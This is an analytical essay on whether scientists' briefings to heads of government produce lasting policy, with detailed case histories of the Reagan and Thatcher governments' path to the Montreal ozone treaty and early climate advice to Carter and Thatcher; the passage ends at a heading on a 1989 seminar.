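# Do Scientific Briefings to Heads of Government Produce Durable Technology Policy?

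## What counts as a briefing, what counts as durable, and why the link is hard to prove

Scientists sometimes warn a head of government directly about a new risk. They have done this over the ozone layer, climate change, pandemics, biological attack, nuclear weapons and, recently, artificial intelligence. Some of these warnings came shortly before treaties and agencies that lasted for decades, while others were followed only by a speech or by an office that the next leader closed.

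Governments began to build regular systems for getting advice from scientists after the Second World War. The early ones mostly served defence (Gluckman, Quirion and colleagues, 2022, *Principles and Structures of Science Advice*), and later ones also covered the environment, social policy and technology.

A briefing produced durable policy only if the policy lasted and the briefing made a difference. Statutes and budgets usually show whether a policy lasted. It is much harder to show that the briefing made a difference, because leaders who agree to hear scientists differ from those who don't, and rules on new risks tend to arrive together with lawsuits, cheap substitutes and frightening headlines.

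### What counts as a briefing

In a scientific briefing, scientists present evidence about a risk directly to a head of government, in person or in writing. A head of government is the person who leads the executive, such as a prime minister or a US president. Bill Clinton's 1998 round table on biological attack qualifies as a briefing. A memo qualifies only if the leader read it, and the usual proof is a note in the margin, a reply, or an aide's record of the leader's reaction.

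A presentation to the cabinet while the leader is elsewhere does not count as a briefing, even if it changes every minister's mind. It may matter a great deal, but the ministers then have to make the case to the leader themselves. Scientists can also shape policy for years through officials alone. The political scientist Peter Haas used the term epistemic community for a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and gain influence over policy on it. A standing assessment body, which is a panel with a continuing mandate to report on the science to governments at set intervals, is also distinct from a briefing, though its chair may well brief a leader. Counting every contact between scientists and the state as a briefing would credit briefings with influence that scientists gained in other ways.

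It is hard to say what counts as a briefing when a science adviser sees the leader every week. Gluckman and colleagues separate formal advice (studies and reports) from informal advice (conversations, comments, feedback) and judge that informal advice is often the most influential. A remark in a corridor leaves no minutes, so the written record historians rely on probably overstates the importance of formal meetings.

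It also matters whether the government asked for the briefing. In *Glossary of Terms*, a draft reference work for the International Network for Governmental Science Advice, Allen and Hernández-Mondragón (2026) distinguish commissioned evidence, which a government has requested, from proactive evidence, which it has not and which may have no ready audience.

### Scarce attention and the science adviser's office

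Political institutions handle many issues at once by dividing them among committees and offices, but a decision at the top requires what Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, calls the "serial shift", a move from many issues in parallel to one at a time. Whatever the leader takes up therefore pushes something else aside. The political scientist Terry Sullivan studied presidents' daily diaries and found that economic management took up about 1.4% of their daily activities on average, according to Live Science's *What does the president do all day?*. If activities are a fair stand-in for time, that is about ten minutes of a twelve-hour day, perhaps because presidents delegate so much of the work. A forty-minute briefing on a risk that has not yet hurt anybody would take four times as long.

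A science adviser's office tries to get some of that time and use it well. Peter Gluckman, who served as the first chief science adviser to a New Zealand prime minister, divides the work into two crafts. Evidence synthesis establishes what researchers know across all the relevant disciplines. Brokerage is the back-and-forth with policymakers that frames the question and explains what is certain, what is uncertain and what follows for the choices on the table. Reports alone are not enough without the brokerage, according to Koi Tū's *Lessons from national science advice*, from a research centre in Auckland. Gluckman and colleagues list four functions for such offices:

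- they answer requests from government
- they look ahead and raise issues unprompted
- they organise advice in a crisis
- they supply knowledge for international negotiations

Some accounts treat access to the head of government as necessary for scientific briefings to work. Countries arrange this access differently. Canada, New Zealand and Britain have had individual chief advisers, the White House has an Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Japan's prime minister chairs the country's science council.

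In this tradition the adviser presents evidence and options and leaves the choice to the politician. Many scientists who have warned leaders also argued for a particular treaty or programme. Their meetings are still briefings, but they mix advice with advocacy, and a leader who discounts the advocacy may discount the evidence too.

### Four tests of durability

A durable policy is a rule, body or programme that outlives the leader who made it and still has money, authority and effect ten years on. In practice this comes down to four tests:

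1. A decision followed the briefing.
2. The decision took a legal or budgetary form.
3. The policy survived a change of leader or party.
4. The policy still worked ten years later.

The second test concerns the instrument, the legal or administrative form a decision takes: speech, memo, executive order, budget line, statute or treaty. A speech on its own fails. An executive order, a US president's written instruction to the government, barely passes because a later president can revoke it without anyone else's approval.

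Ten years is a stricter standard than most scholars apply. *Durable by Design?*, Jordan and Moore's study of European climate policy, notes that the field has no agreed minimum and often accepts one electoral cycle. It examines instruments, goals and outcomes separately, since a law can remain in force while its goals shrink or its effects fade. Some scholars also count any significant amendment as a loss of durability. That standard is a poor fit for technological risk, because the science changes and a rule that never changes will probably stop working. The fourth test therefore concerns a policy's effect and ignores changes to its wording.

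The ten-year mark also has some statistical support. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), cite research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a US federal spending programme has about a one-percent risk of termination in each of its first ten years, after which the risk slowly falls. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik put the yearly risk of either termination or substantial change at four to five percent. Compounded over a decade, those rates leave roughly nine programmes in ten still in existence and only about six in ten without substantial change. So a programme's survival for ten years proves little about the effect of a scientific briefing, because most spending programmes last that long without any involvement from scientists.

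The tests can also apply to the adviser's office itself. The office of the European Commission's first chief scientific adviser lasted for a single presidential term, and the Commission then replaced it with a group of seven advisers and a secretariat. The office's function passed the third test, although the office itself did not.

### From attention to survival

The four tests correspond to the steps in a chain. A briefing gets a leader's attention, that attention leads to a decision, the decision takes the form of an instrument, and the instrument may or may not survive.

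In an invented example, three plant pathologists spend forty minutes showing a prime minister that a new strain of wheat rust could destroy a third of her country's harvest within five years. She cancels her next appointment to ask more questions, and a week later she announces a national reserve of resistant seed. Her finance minister is short of money and pays for it out of that year's contingency fund, and four people in her own office run it. Two years later she loses an election. Her successor doesn't oppose the reserve but wants the four posts for a housing programme, so it closes. The briefing persuaded the prime minister, but the policy it produced lasted only two years.

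Now suppose parliament had passed a Seed Reserve Act with an annual sum for growers who keep stocks under contract. The growers build cold stores. When the new government proposes to close the reserve, the growers lobby and it stays open. But the act names six varieties, the rust evolves, and by the tenth year none of the six resists it. The reserve still has staff and a budget but no longer protects the harvest. Jordan and Moore use "drift" for this kind of failure, in which a policy stays the same while conditions change.

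A briefing can also change how decision-makers understand a problem without producing an immediate decision, which Allen and Hernández-Mondragón call conceptual impact. For example, the prime minister might listen, do nothing, and then recognise the disease when it reaches the border three years later. That briefing would count as a failure under the first test. This is a real drawback of the test, but under a looser one almost any later policy could be credited to almost any meeting.

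Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, has done much of the work on the last link. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that analysts usually ask whether a policy can pass and rarely whether it will last. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik argued that the reforms that last break up the existing arrangement of agencies and interests and change the politics around it. His clearest example of success is airline deregulation. In 1978, Congress passed a law that set an end date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected airlines from competition. By contrast, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 left the rules for passing tax bills unchanged, and lobbyists won their loopholes back.

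Patashnik and Zelizer describe several other ways a law can fail. Congress can spread the money too thinly, as it did with the Model Cities programme in the 1960s. The programme's designers meant to concentrate aid on a dozen distressed cities, but by the time the bill passed, 227 congressional districts were eligible to share the same total, and nobody cared enough to defend the programme. Opponents can also win after the vote. In 1988 Congress passed a law on catastrophic medical costs for the elderly by a wide margin, then repealed it about a year later, after critics had falsely told all pensioners that they would pay the top premium of $800. Opponents of a law that began in a crisis can also argue that the crisis is over.

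These are American domestic laws, mostly about money, so applying their lessons to treaties or safety rules takes some extrapolation. If anything, the prospects there look worse. Controls on a dangerous technology tend to put heavy costs on a few firms and spread the benefits thinly over everyone, a pattern that Patashnik, in the Niskanen interview, described as likely to run into trouble. Scientists in a briefing can address this only if they discuss the policy instrument as well as the risk. The pathologists in the example would have needed to ask for an act, contracts and a procedure for updating the list of varieties.

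### The selection problem and the rival explanations

Leaders who ask to be briefed may already have been inclined to act, which creates a selection problem. A prime minister who asks plant pathologists for a briefing, for example, may have grown up on a farm and wanted a seed reserve for years.

Comparing briefed leaders with unbriefed ones can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Of 100 leaders, 40 are inclined to act on some risk and 60 are not. Inclined leaders act 70% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, whether or not they are briefed. Thirty of the inclined leaders get a briefing, but only ten of the others do. Among the 40 briefed leaders, 22 will act, or 55%. Among the 60 unbriefed leaders, 12 will act, or 20%. Anyone who compared the two groups would conclude that a briefing makes action nearly three times as likely, even though the example assumes that briefings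 have no effect.

This problem is greatest for briefings that leaders requested, because they may already have favored the policy. Unsolicited warnings are a better test, though fewer of them reach the leader. The most informative cases are those where documents show what the leader thought before the meeting, especially if the leader was hostile or the leader's own advisers disagreed.

Even a leader with no prior leaning may act for reasons that have little to do with the scientists. Five rival explanations come up again and again, and all five figure in the argument over why Ronald Reagan decided in 1987 to back an ozone treaty:

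- Cost. Action was cheap compared with the damage it prevented, so most governments would have taken it.
- Available substitutes. Someone already had a replacement for the dangerous product or practice, as when resistant wheat is sitting in a seed bank.
- Industry interest. Firms stood to gain from the rule, or preferred one national or global rule to a patchwork.
- A visible crisis. Rust had just ruined the harvest next door and voters had seen the pictures.
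- Pressure from courts or legislatures. A judge had set a deadline or a committee had a bill ready, and the leader was choosing between acting now and having to act later.

The political scientist John Kingdon describes a policy window as a limited period when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide, and an advocate can push an issue through. On this account, a briefing may matter mostly for its timing.

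Rival explanations for a policy do not always rule out the briefing. If the leader learned from the scientists that a cheap substitute existed, both the substitute and the briefing help explain the policy. A crisis can also cause both the briefing and the policy, in which case the meeting may have shaped the details of a decision that was coming anyway. It helps to ask whether the briefing changed the leader's decision to act, or the timing, strictness or choice of policy instrument.

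### What each kind of evidence can show

Documentary case histories give the most direct evidence of what happened in a briefing. Minutes, drafts and marginal notes can establish who argued for what and whether the leader's position changed. They cannot show what the same leader would have done without the meeting, and people who were present tend to exaggerate their own part in their memoirs. Historians also write more about treaties that lasted than about promises that lapsed. Jordan and Moore make the same complaint about policy research, which often starts from the most durable policies and traces their origins. This leaves out what they call the "non-cases", policies that governments adopted and then failed to keep.

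Comparing treaties is a better way to weigh rival explanations. If two problems involve similar science but different costs, comparing their treaties gives some idea of how much cost mattered. But there are few such treaties, they differ in many ways at once, and comparing them reveals little about the effect of any one meeting.

Statistics on how long agencies, orders and commitments last give a base rate for judging a success story, and they can show which instruments survive a change of party. But the datasets generally do not record whether a scientist briefed anyone. Averages can also mislead about a single policy. Laws tend to fare better when the party that passed them stays in power, yet Patashnik and Zelizer point out that the 1986 tax reform began to unravel under George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when it passed and pushed for new corporate loopholes as president.

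Experiments on officials solve the selection problem because researchers decide at random who sees the evidence. But the subjects are rarely heads of government, and researchers can usually measure only a belief or an early choice, not whether a policy survives for ten years.

The record on AI has the opposite weakness. It concerns real leaders and real decisions but is short. The intergovernmental AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so no body they produced can reach the ten-year mark before late 2033. The third test can already be applied, because the UK and the US have both changed governments since then.

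## Ozone: how the United States and Britain came to back a treaty, 1986 to 1990

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out most of the chemicals that destroy ozone, passes all four tests of durability, but it is much less clear that a scientific briefing produced it. In Washington, scientists briefed cabinet officials, and agency heads, economists and diplomats then took the case to Ronald Reagan. In London, Margaret Thatcher took up the cause only after her government had signed the treaty.

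### What scientists knew in 1987

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were standard chemicals in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans. They last 75 to 100 years, long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms that each destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosol sprays. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, which no model had predicted.

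Officials in Washington did not treat the Antarctic hole as proof that they had to act, although people now tend to remember it that way. According to a fact sheet in the Reagan Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a folder of cabinet papers, nobody had established the hole's cause. Ground stations showed no global trend in ozone. Satellites showed a decline, which might have come from CFCs, a volcanic eruption or a drifting sensor. Lee Thomas, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote in draft testimony to the Senate, held in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone* file, that the decisions so far had assumed too little was known about the hole to blame CFCs. He added that early results from an Antarctic expedition pointed to chlorine. The American case for a treaty therefore rested on forecasts of future damage,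 and a sceptic in the cabinet could point to plenty of uncertainty.

### A divided cabinet

In November 1986 the State Department authorised its negotiators to seek a freeze on CFCs and then long-term cuts of up to 95%. By the end of April 1987 the international talks had produced a draft known as the Chairman's Text. It proposed a freeze at 1986 levels, an automatic 20% cut, and a further 30% cut whose legal form was still undecided.

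As the proposed cuts became concrete, several agencies asked the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee, to review the American position. Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, led the opposition to deep cuts. Newspapers mocked him for reportedly proposing hats and sunscreen in place of a treaty (Waxman, 2019, *Reagan Administration Officials at First Dismissed the Ozone Hole. Here's What Changed*).

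The closest thing to a scientific briefing was a meeting at 2 p.m. on 20 May in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. The participant list names Robert Watson, who ran upper-atmosphere research at NASA, as a presenter alongside Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, and a Justice Department official. It names Attorney General Edwin Meese as chair. Reagan is not listed, so the briefing was for cabinet members and their deputies rather than the president.

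In a memo for the next round, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Benedick (1987) wrote that the earlier meeting had failed to resolve deep divisions among the agencies. Meese recalled that several members had left with questions about the scientific facts, the health effects and the costs.

### The economists' numbers

On 15 May Thomas Moore, a member of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, sent the committee's staff an analysis that addressed the question of costs. He took the forecasts in the EPA's risk assessment, which drew on the atmospheric scientists' models, and converted them into dollars.

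Moore estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would avoid about 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075, at a cost of at most $13 billion. He put the benefits at about 100 times the costs, which implies a total of some $1.3 trillion, or roughly $1.3 million for each death avoided.

The calculation understated the benefits by leaving out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and damage to crops. It also tended to overstate them by assuming that people would not change their habits in the sun and that doctors would not find better treatments. Neither problem matters much with a ratio this large. If Moore had overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still have been ten times the costs. The cost estimates were also uncertain. Industry put the cost of a freeze at about $1 billion up to the year 2000, while an early EPA draft put the cost of a freeze on the two main CFCs at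 around $200 million, but both figures were tiny beside the benefits.

The economists' change of mind mattered because they usually sided with Hodel's camp on regulation. The Council of Economic Advisers opened its talking points for the later meeting with Reagan, *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), by admitting that it had been sceptical and comparing past environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf. It then endorsed a strong treaty.

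But the famous ratio applied to the part of the plan that most agencies already accepted. The main dispute was over the further 30% cut. Moore estimated that this cut would save another 78,700 lives, about 7% of the total, and gave it a much smaller ratio. He still thought it was justified, partly because it would come only after another scientific review. Someone relying only on his memo could reasonably have chosen to stop at 20% and wait.

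### From Shultz's letter to Reagan's initials

Secretary of State George Shultz worried that the review would undo months of negotiation. His assistant secretary, John Negroponte, urged him to intervene, and on 1 June Shultz wrote to Meese. He accepted that scientific certainty was probably out of reach, but said he was impressed by the growing agreement among scientists, much of it due to American research. He also warned that a retreat would embarrass the United States abroad and invite Congress or the courts to impose controls on American firms alone. He proposed that the negotiators carry on under their existing authority and that, if colleagues had compelling objections, the matter go to the president without further delay.

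Meese (1987) replied the next day. He kept the issue inside the committee for another round but promised to take it to Reagan straight after a meeting on 11 June.

Reagan met with the Domestic Policy Council on 18 June. Thomas and John Whitehead, Shultz's deputy, argued for a strong treaty. In his *Diary Entry* (1987) for that day, Reagan wrote that he had to decide on instructions for the negotiators and added, "Right now I dont have the answers." The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified records, dates the entry to the morning of the meeting. That seems wrong, since the entry also covers the afternoon's appointments and ends with Reagan going upstairs. He therefore seems to have been undecided even after hearing the arguments.

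That evening Whitehead sent a short summary of the State Department's position to Howard Baker, the White House chief of staff. Six days later, on 24 June, Reagan saw an options paper from the Domestic Policy Council that set out ten issues and each agency's view on them. The committee had agreed unanimously on the freeze. On the further 30% cut it had split three ways:

- State and the EPA wanted the cut to happen automatically unless two thirds of the treaty's members voted to stop it.
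- Health, Justice, Energy, Defense, the trade representative and the Council on Environmental Quality wanted it to happen only if a majority voted for it.
- Commerce, Interior and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy did not want to schedule it at all.

Reagan put his initials beside the automatic cut, which only two agencies had backed, and sided with the State Department on the other contested issues. The White House (1987) sent out the formal instructions in a memorandum the next day. They covered the freeze, both cuts, trade restrictions on countries that stayed out of the treaty, and regular scientific assessments, but did not explain his choices.

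### What moved Reagan

The scientific evidence had most of its influence before the question reached President Reagan. By June no agency opposed a freeze, and the options paper reported that most scientists expected significant ozone loss by 2040 without global action. Fifteen years earlier, nobody would have proposed a freeze on refrigerants to a president. But the evidence did not favor a 50% cut over a 20% one, and the president's science office was the only agency that opposed scheduling even the 20% cut. Reagan overruled the office, which had direct access to him, and the policy it had opposed lasted.

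The economists' analysis made it hard for Hodel's side to claim that the treaty would cost too much. The National Security Archive gives it a major role, and Benedick wrote in his later history of the negotiations that it swayed officials who had stayed out of the dispute. It probably influenced undecided cabinet members more than the final choice, since Moore's figures gave little support for the 30% cut.

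Benedick gave most of the credit to Shultz's interventions behind the scenes. He worked for Shultz, so his account may be biased, but the documents fit it fairly well. Shultz pushed for a presidential decision when the committee was drifting, and Reagan initialled his department's recommendations. It is less clear how the final push reached Reagan. The White House's *Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1987), the official log of his appointments, shows no meeting on ozone between 19 and 24 June. Whitehead saw the president on 19 June, but for a fifteen-minute briefing on Chad. Baker, who had Whitehead's letter, saw Reagan on 19, 23 and 24 June.

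The threat of controls on American firms alone comes up in nearly all the papers. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA, and a court order required the agency to propose a decision on further CFC rules. The Clean Air Act set a low threshold, requiring the EPA to act if a substance could reasonably be expected to harm health through the ozone layer. In May the agency and the group asked the court to move the deadline to December so that a domestic proposal would not upset the talks. On 5 June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a treaty with a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50%. Of the three options presented to Reagan, only the one he chose came close to that, and he would need two thirds of the same Senate to ratify any treaty.

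Industry's position had also shifted. The main lobby of CFC makers and users dropped its total opposition to controls in September 1986, and by the following June Shultz wrote that American industry favoured at least a global freeze. Substitutes were not yet on sale. A panel of chemists and engineers convened by the EPA concluded that the obstacle was the lack of a market, because nobody would buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs sold for 60 or 70 cents a pound. It thought firms could sell replacements within six years if governments regulated worldwide. The treaty was therefore partly a way to create the substitutes needed to make its controls tolerable.

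Surgeons had removed a cancerous growth from Reagan's nose in 1985, and Shultz, speaking to documentary makers decades later, thought this and Reagan's love of riding outdoors might have helped him see the point of a treaty. Thomas remembered business support as important. The Iran-Contra hearings had also weakened Reagan's conservative allies in the summer of 1987. These explanations are hard to test, and recollections from 2019 are weak evidence about a week in 1987.

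The prospect of unilateral controls probably explains why Reagan wanted some treaty, and the State Department's advocacy, with the economists' support, probably explains why he asked for a strong one. The record doesn't settle the matter. The Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone* (2025), a guide to its files, lists minutes of the 18 June meeting, but Reagan had not yet decided when the meeting ended, so the minutes cannot show why he chose as he did. The diary records a briefing from Thomas on 18 September, but that was two days after the treaty was signed, too late to have changed his mind.

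### Thatcher and the London conference

Britain negotiated through the European Community, which at first wanted much weaker controls than the United States did. Like Japan and the Soviet Union, the Community wanted to control only two CFCs. By May 1987 it had proposed a freeze and an automatic 20% cut and had agreed to consider the further 30%, though its Commission kept resisting. ICI, a British company, was one of Europe's large CFC producers, and British officials were among the more reluctant. In July Whitehead reported that Canada, Norway and New Zealand openly supported the American position and that Belgium and Denmark supported it quietly, but he did not list Britain as a supporter.

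Britain signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 but showed little urgency. Two months later, a minister told Parliament that Britain had sent Brussels suggestions for implementing the treaty and would host a meeting on cooperation between European scientists (Hansard, 1987).

Thatcher had studied chemistry at Oxford and worked as a research chemist before she entered politics, so she could follow the argument about chlorine without much help. In September 1988, in a speech to the Royal Society now remembered mainly for its passage on climate, she cited the British Antarctic Survey's discovery and called support for the Montreal agreement common sense. The speech is good evidence that British ozone science had reached her, but she could have learned of it without a private meeting, since Farman's paper had been public for three years. New evidence had also appeared since Montreal. In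 the spring of 1988 an international panel found ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, where her voters and most of Britain's customers lived, and scientists meeting in the Netherlands confirmed the finding that October.

In February 1989 Thatcher told Parliament that she and the Environment Secretary would convene an international conference on saving the ozone layer. She took a close interest in her closing speech, which she wanted to be brief, broad and political, according to a letter in 10 Downing Street's file *Prime Minister's Speech at the Ozone Conference* (1989). *Saving the Ozone Layer Conference* (Powell, 1989) shows that her private secretary went over the text with her on 3 March and proposed reviewing it again once the conference was under way, in case the proceedings called for changes.

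The conference ran from 5 to 7 March. The programme in Hansard (1989) put the science first, and the speakers included Farman, Rowland, Watson and a representative of the French CFC producer Atochem. Watson's name had been on the list for the Roosevelt Room two years before. His audience now included ministers from around the world, invited by a prime minister who had already made up her mind.

Thatcher's own position was cautious for the host of such a conference. On the last day she ruled out a legal ban on CFCs for the time being and asked shoppers to choose products made with substitutes, according to the LBC/IRN radio report *PM Thatcher ruled out legal ban of CFC's for the time being* (1989). She told Channel 4 that the conference had raised public awareness and that several countries had decided to sign the treaty. As host, she had reason to describe it as a success, but new signatures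 can be counted. In the same month European countries and the United States agreed on faster cuts. Developing countries objected, citing the price of substitutes and the remaining scientific uncertainty, and their objection shaped the next round of negotiations.

Thatcher's March 1989 conference illustrates the selection problem. She assembled the scientists because she already backed the treaty, so their briefing does not explain her support. The conference could still affect how many other governments joined and how fast they moved.

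### How the protocol tightens

The original protocol was too weak. According to a January 1988 newsletter on the EJnet site, even the full 50% cut would not save the ozone layer by itself, although it should create a market for substitutes. Scholars still dispute how much of the treaty's later success came from its design and how much from the low cost of giving up CFCs, but the design did let governments strengthen it quickly.

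The Chairman's Text already contained the protocol's most important feature, a schedule for reviewing the controls with scientific advice. Members would review them starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and would convene a panel of scientific experts at least a year before each review. The protocol therefore had a standing assessment body, and scientists did not have to get a meeting with each new president. Watson went on to co-chair the early assessments.

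Members can then act on the findings without negotiating a new treaty. If they fail to reach consensus, they can bring forward or deepen the cuts for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote. This adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years.

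The automatic cut that Reagan approved follows similar logic. Under the rule he chose, 16 of the 24 countries that signed at Montreal would have had to vote to cancel the 30% cut. Under the rule that most of his cabinet preferred, 12 could have blocked it by withholding their votes. A new government that disliked the policy could then have helped delay the cut just by not voting for it.

If one country cuts its CFC production and another does not, factories can move and the ozone layer gains little. The protocol therefore restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. A country that refused to join lost access to suppliers and customers in member countries, and this loss grew as more countries joined. American officials wanted the restrictions partly to protect their own industry, and agencies that agreed on little else, including Hodel's department, supported them.

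Poor countries complained, fairly, that they had caused little of the damage and would pay more for refrigerators. The 1987 treaty gave them a grace period, but for many of them this was not enough. In June 1990 the members met in London and created a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. Thatcher told the meeting that Britain would contribute $9 million, according to LBC/IRN's *Thatcher on ozone layer* (1990). The members also raised the target for CFCs from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later governments brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

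In August 1988 the EPA ordered American cuts that matched the protocol. In 1990 Congress wrote ozone protection into the Clean Air Act amendments, a change listed in the New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. A later president who wanted to drop the policy would have had to undo both a treaty and a statute.

The protocol's members have since used it to address a problem its drafters did not have in mind. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs, do not deplete ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. Governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016 agreed an amendment to cut these gases gradually.

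### The protocol after four decades

Every country in the world has ratified the protocol. The scientific assessment of October 2022 found the ozone layer on track to recover within decades, and the next assessment in the four-year cycle was due in 2026. In June 2024 a study reported that hydrochlorofluorocarbons, interim replacements for CFCs that still do some harm to ozone, were declining in the atmosphere faster than expected. The EPA estimates that the treaty will have prevented about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That is more than twice Moore's figure, but the EPA's estimate covers more people and a much stricter treaty. The treaty also avoids 0.5 to 1°C of warming by 2100.

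The protocol's weak points are its funding and monitoring. Donor governments have to refill the fund every three years, so each round depends on who is in office. Enforcement depends on instruments that can detect a breach. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Governments pay for the monitoring stations and satellites out of ordinary research budgets, and a government could cut that funding without violating the protocol, even though the cut would make another breach much harder to detect.

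## Climate: Carter's memo, Thatcher's seminar and what followed

Jimmy Carter received a written warning about carbon dioxide ten years before Reagan chose a strong ozone treaty. In 1989, Margaret Thatcher and her cabinet spent a whole day listening to climate experts. Both were scientific briefings in the strict sense, but neither led directly to a limit on emissions. Most lasting climate institutions had other origins, though one research centre may be an exception.

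### One page for Carter

On 7 July 1977 Carter's science adviser, the geophysicist Frank Press (1977), summarised the problem in a one-page memo, *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change*. He wrote that burning fossil fuels had already raised carbon dioxide to 12% above its pre-industrial level and could raise it to between 1.5 and 2 times that level within 60 years. He expected this to cause warming of 0.5 to 5°C, and warned that a rapid change could cause large crop failures. He also wrote that the effects would become evident soon after 2000, by which time it would be too late to switch fuels quickly. His forecast of the concentration has held up well. It is now about 430 parts per million, roughly 1.5 times the pre-industrial level, with eleven years of the 60-year period left.

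His advice was much milder than the memo's title. He told Carter that the science did not justify emergency limits on fossil fuels in the near term, and that the response should be "neither complacent nor panicky". He wanted the government to take carbon dioxide into account in its long-term energy strategy, use more nuclear power, and fund basic research on solar power and biomass in case nuclear power fell short. He also mentioned a national climate research programme that he was already planning with the budget office.

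The memo is stamped "SEEN", which shows that it reached Carter but not how carefully he read it. James Schlesinger, his energy adviser and soon afterwards the first Secretary of Energy, attached a note calling the policy implications "still too uncertain to warrant Presidential involvement and policy initiatives". Press had not asked for controls, so Carter could follow Schlesinger's advice and still do most of what Press wanted. CleanTechnica's *The 1977 Climate Memo That Could Have Changed The Course Of History* (2022), which includes the note, therefore seems to go too far in presenting the episode as a missed chance.

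Carter also had a more urgent energy problem, dependence on foreign oil. Stuart Eizenstat, his domestic policy chief, recalled that the administration thought this dependence was dangerous, so it promoted conservation while encouraging domestic oil and gas production. In 1980 Carter signed the Energy Security Act, which set up a corporation to subsidise liquid fuels made from coal and shale. The act also ordered a study of how much carbon dioxide such fuels would add to the atmosphere.

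### The research programmes, 1977 to 1981

Congress passed the National Climate Program Act in September 1978, creating an office to coordinate climate research across the federal agencies. The office was needed because climate scientists in the 1970s were too few and too disorganised to push through a unified programme themselves, according to *Government* (Weart, 2018), a history of climate research in Washington. But a House committee had held hearings on such a law in 1976, before Carter took office, so the memo cannot have started it, and Press's support at most helped it along.

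In 1979 Press asked the National Academy of Sciences to check whether the climate models were believable. A panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney concluded that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. This range outlasted the programmes around it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, used it in 1990 and again in 2013.

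The largest effort was in the Department of Energy. An online exhibit by the American Institute of Physics traces its history through the papers of William Elliott, an atmospheric scientist who worked on it. The idea went back at least to March 1975, when a physicist at the Livermore laboratory wrote to a colleague that officials were planning a century of coal without considering carbon dioxide. In May 1977, some weeks before Press's memo, an official was asking the budget office for money. The resulting Carbon Dioxide Effects Research and Assessment programme began in 1978. It covered the carbon cycle, climate models, environmental effects, social and economic studies, and ways of reducing the damage.

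The Department of Energy's carbon dioxide programme lasted three years. Reagan had campaigned on shrinking the department, and his administration sharply cut the programme's funding within months of taking office in 1981. Al Gore, then a congressman, held a hearing, but the programme did not recover. The department went on funding some carbon dioxide research during the 1980s, though the cuts hit the social and economic work particularly hard. Carter's scientists had argued that uncertainty was the reason to do more research, but it also made the research easy for Reagan's officials to cut. The programme was vulnerable because it was a budget line in that department and its main supporters were the scientists it funded.

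Elliott doubted that better evidence would have changed much. In a letter from about 1977, he wrote that no amount of preaching would persuade people to accept a lower standard of living to avoid a few degrees of warming in 50 years. He thought only a substitute fuel at about the same cost might make a difference.

### How Thatcher came to the subject

Thatcher was not receptive at first. When John Ashworth, the government's chief scientist, tried to brief her on climate in 1980, she is said to have asked, "you want me to worry about the weather?" The history blog All Our Yesterdays repeats the remark in a post that draws on the historian Jon Agar's study of the period. If the remark is accurate, the selection problem is smaller here, because Thatcher had no inclination to act at first and later changed her mind.

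Crispin Tickell, a Foreign Office diplomat, did most to change it. In May 1984, on a flight back from Paris, Thatcher asked her officials for new ideas for the coming G7 summit in London. Tickell, who had written a book on climate and world affairs during a fellowship at Harvard, suggested climate change. According to Darwall's *Thatcher* (2013), she called him to Downing Street the next day to explain it. In their communiqué, the G7 leaders mentioned climate among other environmental problems and told environment ministers to report back the following year. The ministers did so, but little else followed.

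After Tickell became ambassador to the United Nations in 1987, Thatcher twice recalled him from New York to brief her, and while on holiday in the summer of 1988 he suggested that she give a major speech. She spent two weekends on the draft with a policy adviser and delivered it to the Royal Society on 27 September. The BBC decided not to cover a speech on climate on the television news. Ministers had not discussed the speech's commitment to sustainable development beforehand, and Thatcher had not discussed it with her chancellor, Nigel Lawson.

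Thatcher trusted Tickell and came to share his view over four years of repeated meetings, rather than after any single one. A strict definition of a scientific briefing would exclude these meetings because Tickell was not a scientist. Other pressures were growing too. A scientific conference in Toronto in June 1988 had called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, and public concern about the environment was rising.

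### The seminar of 26 April 1989

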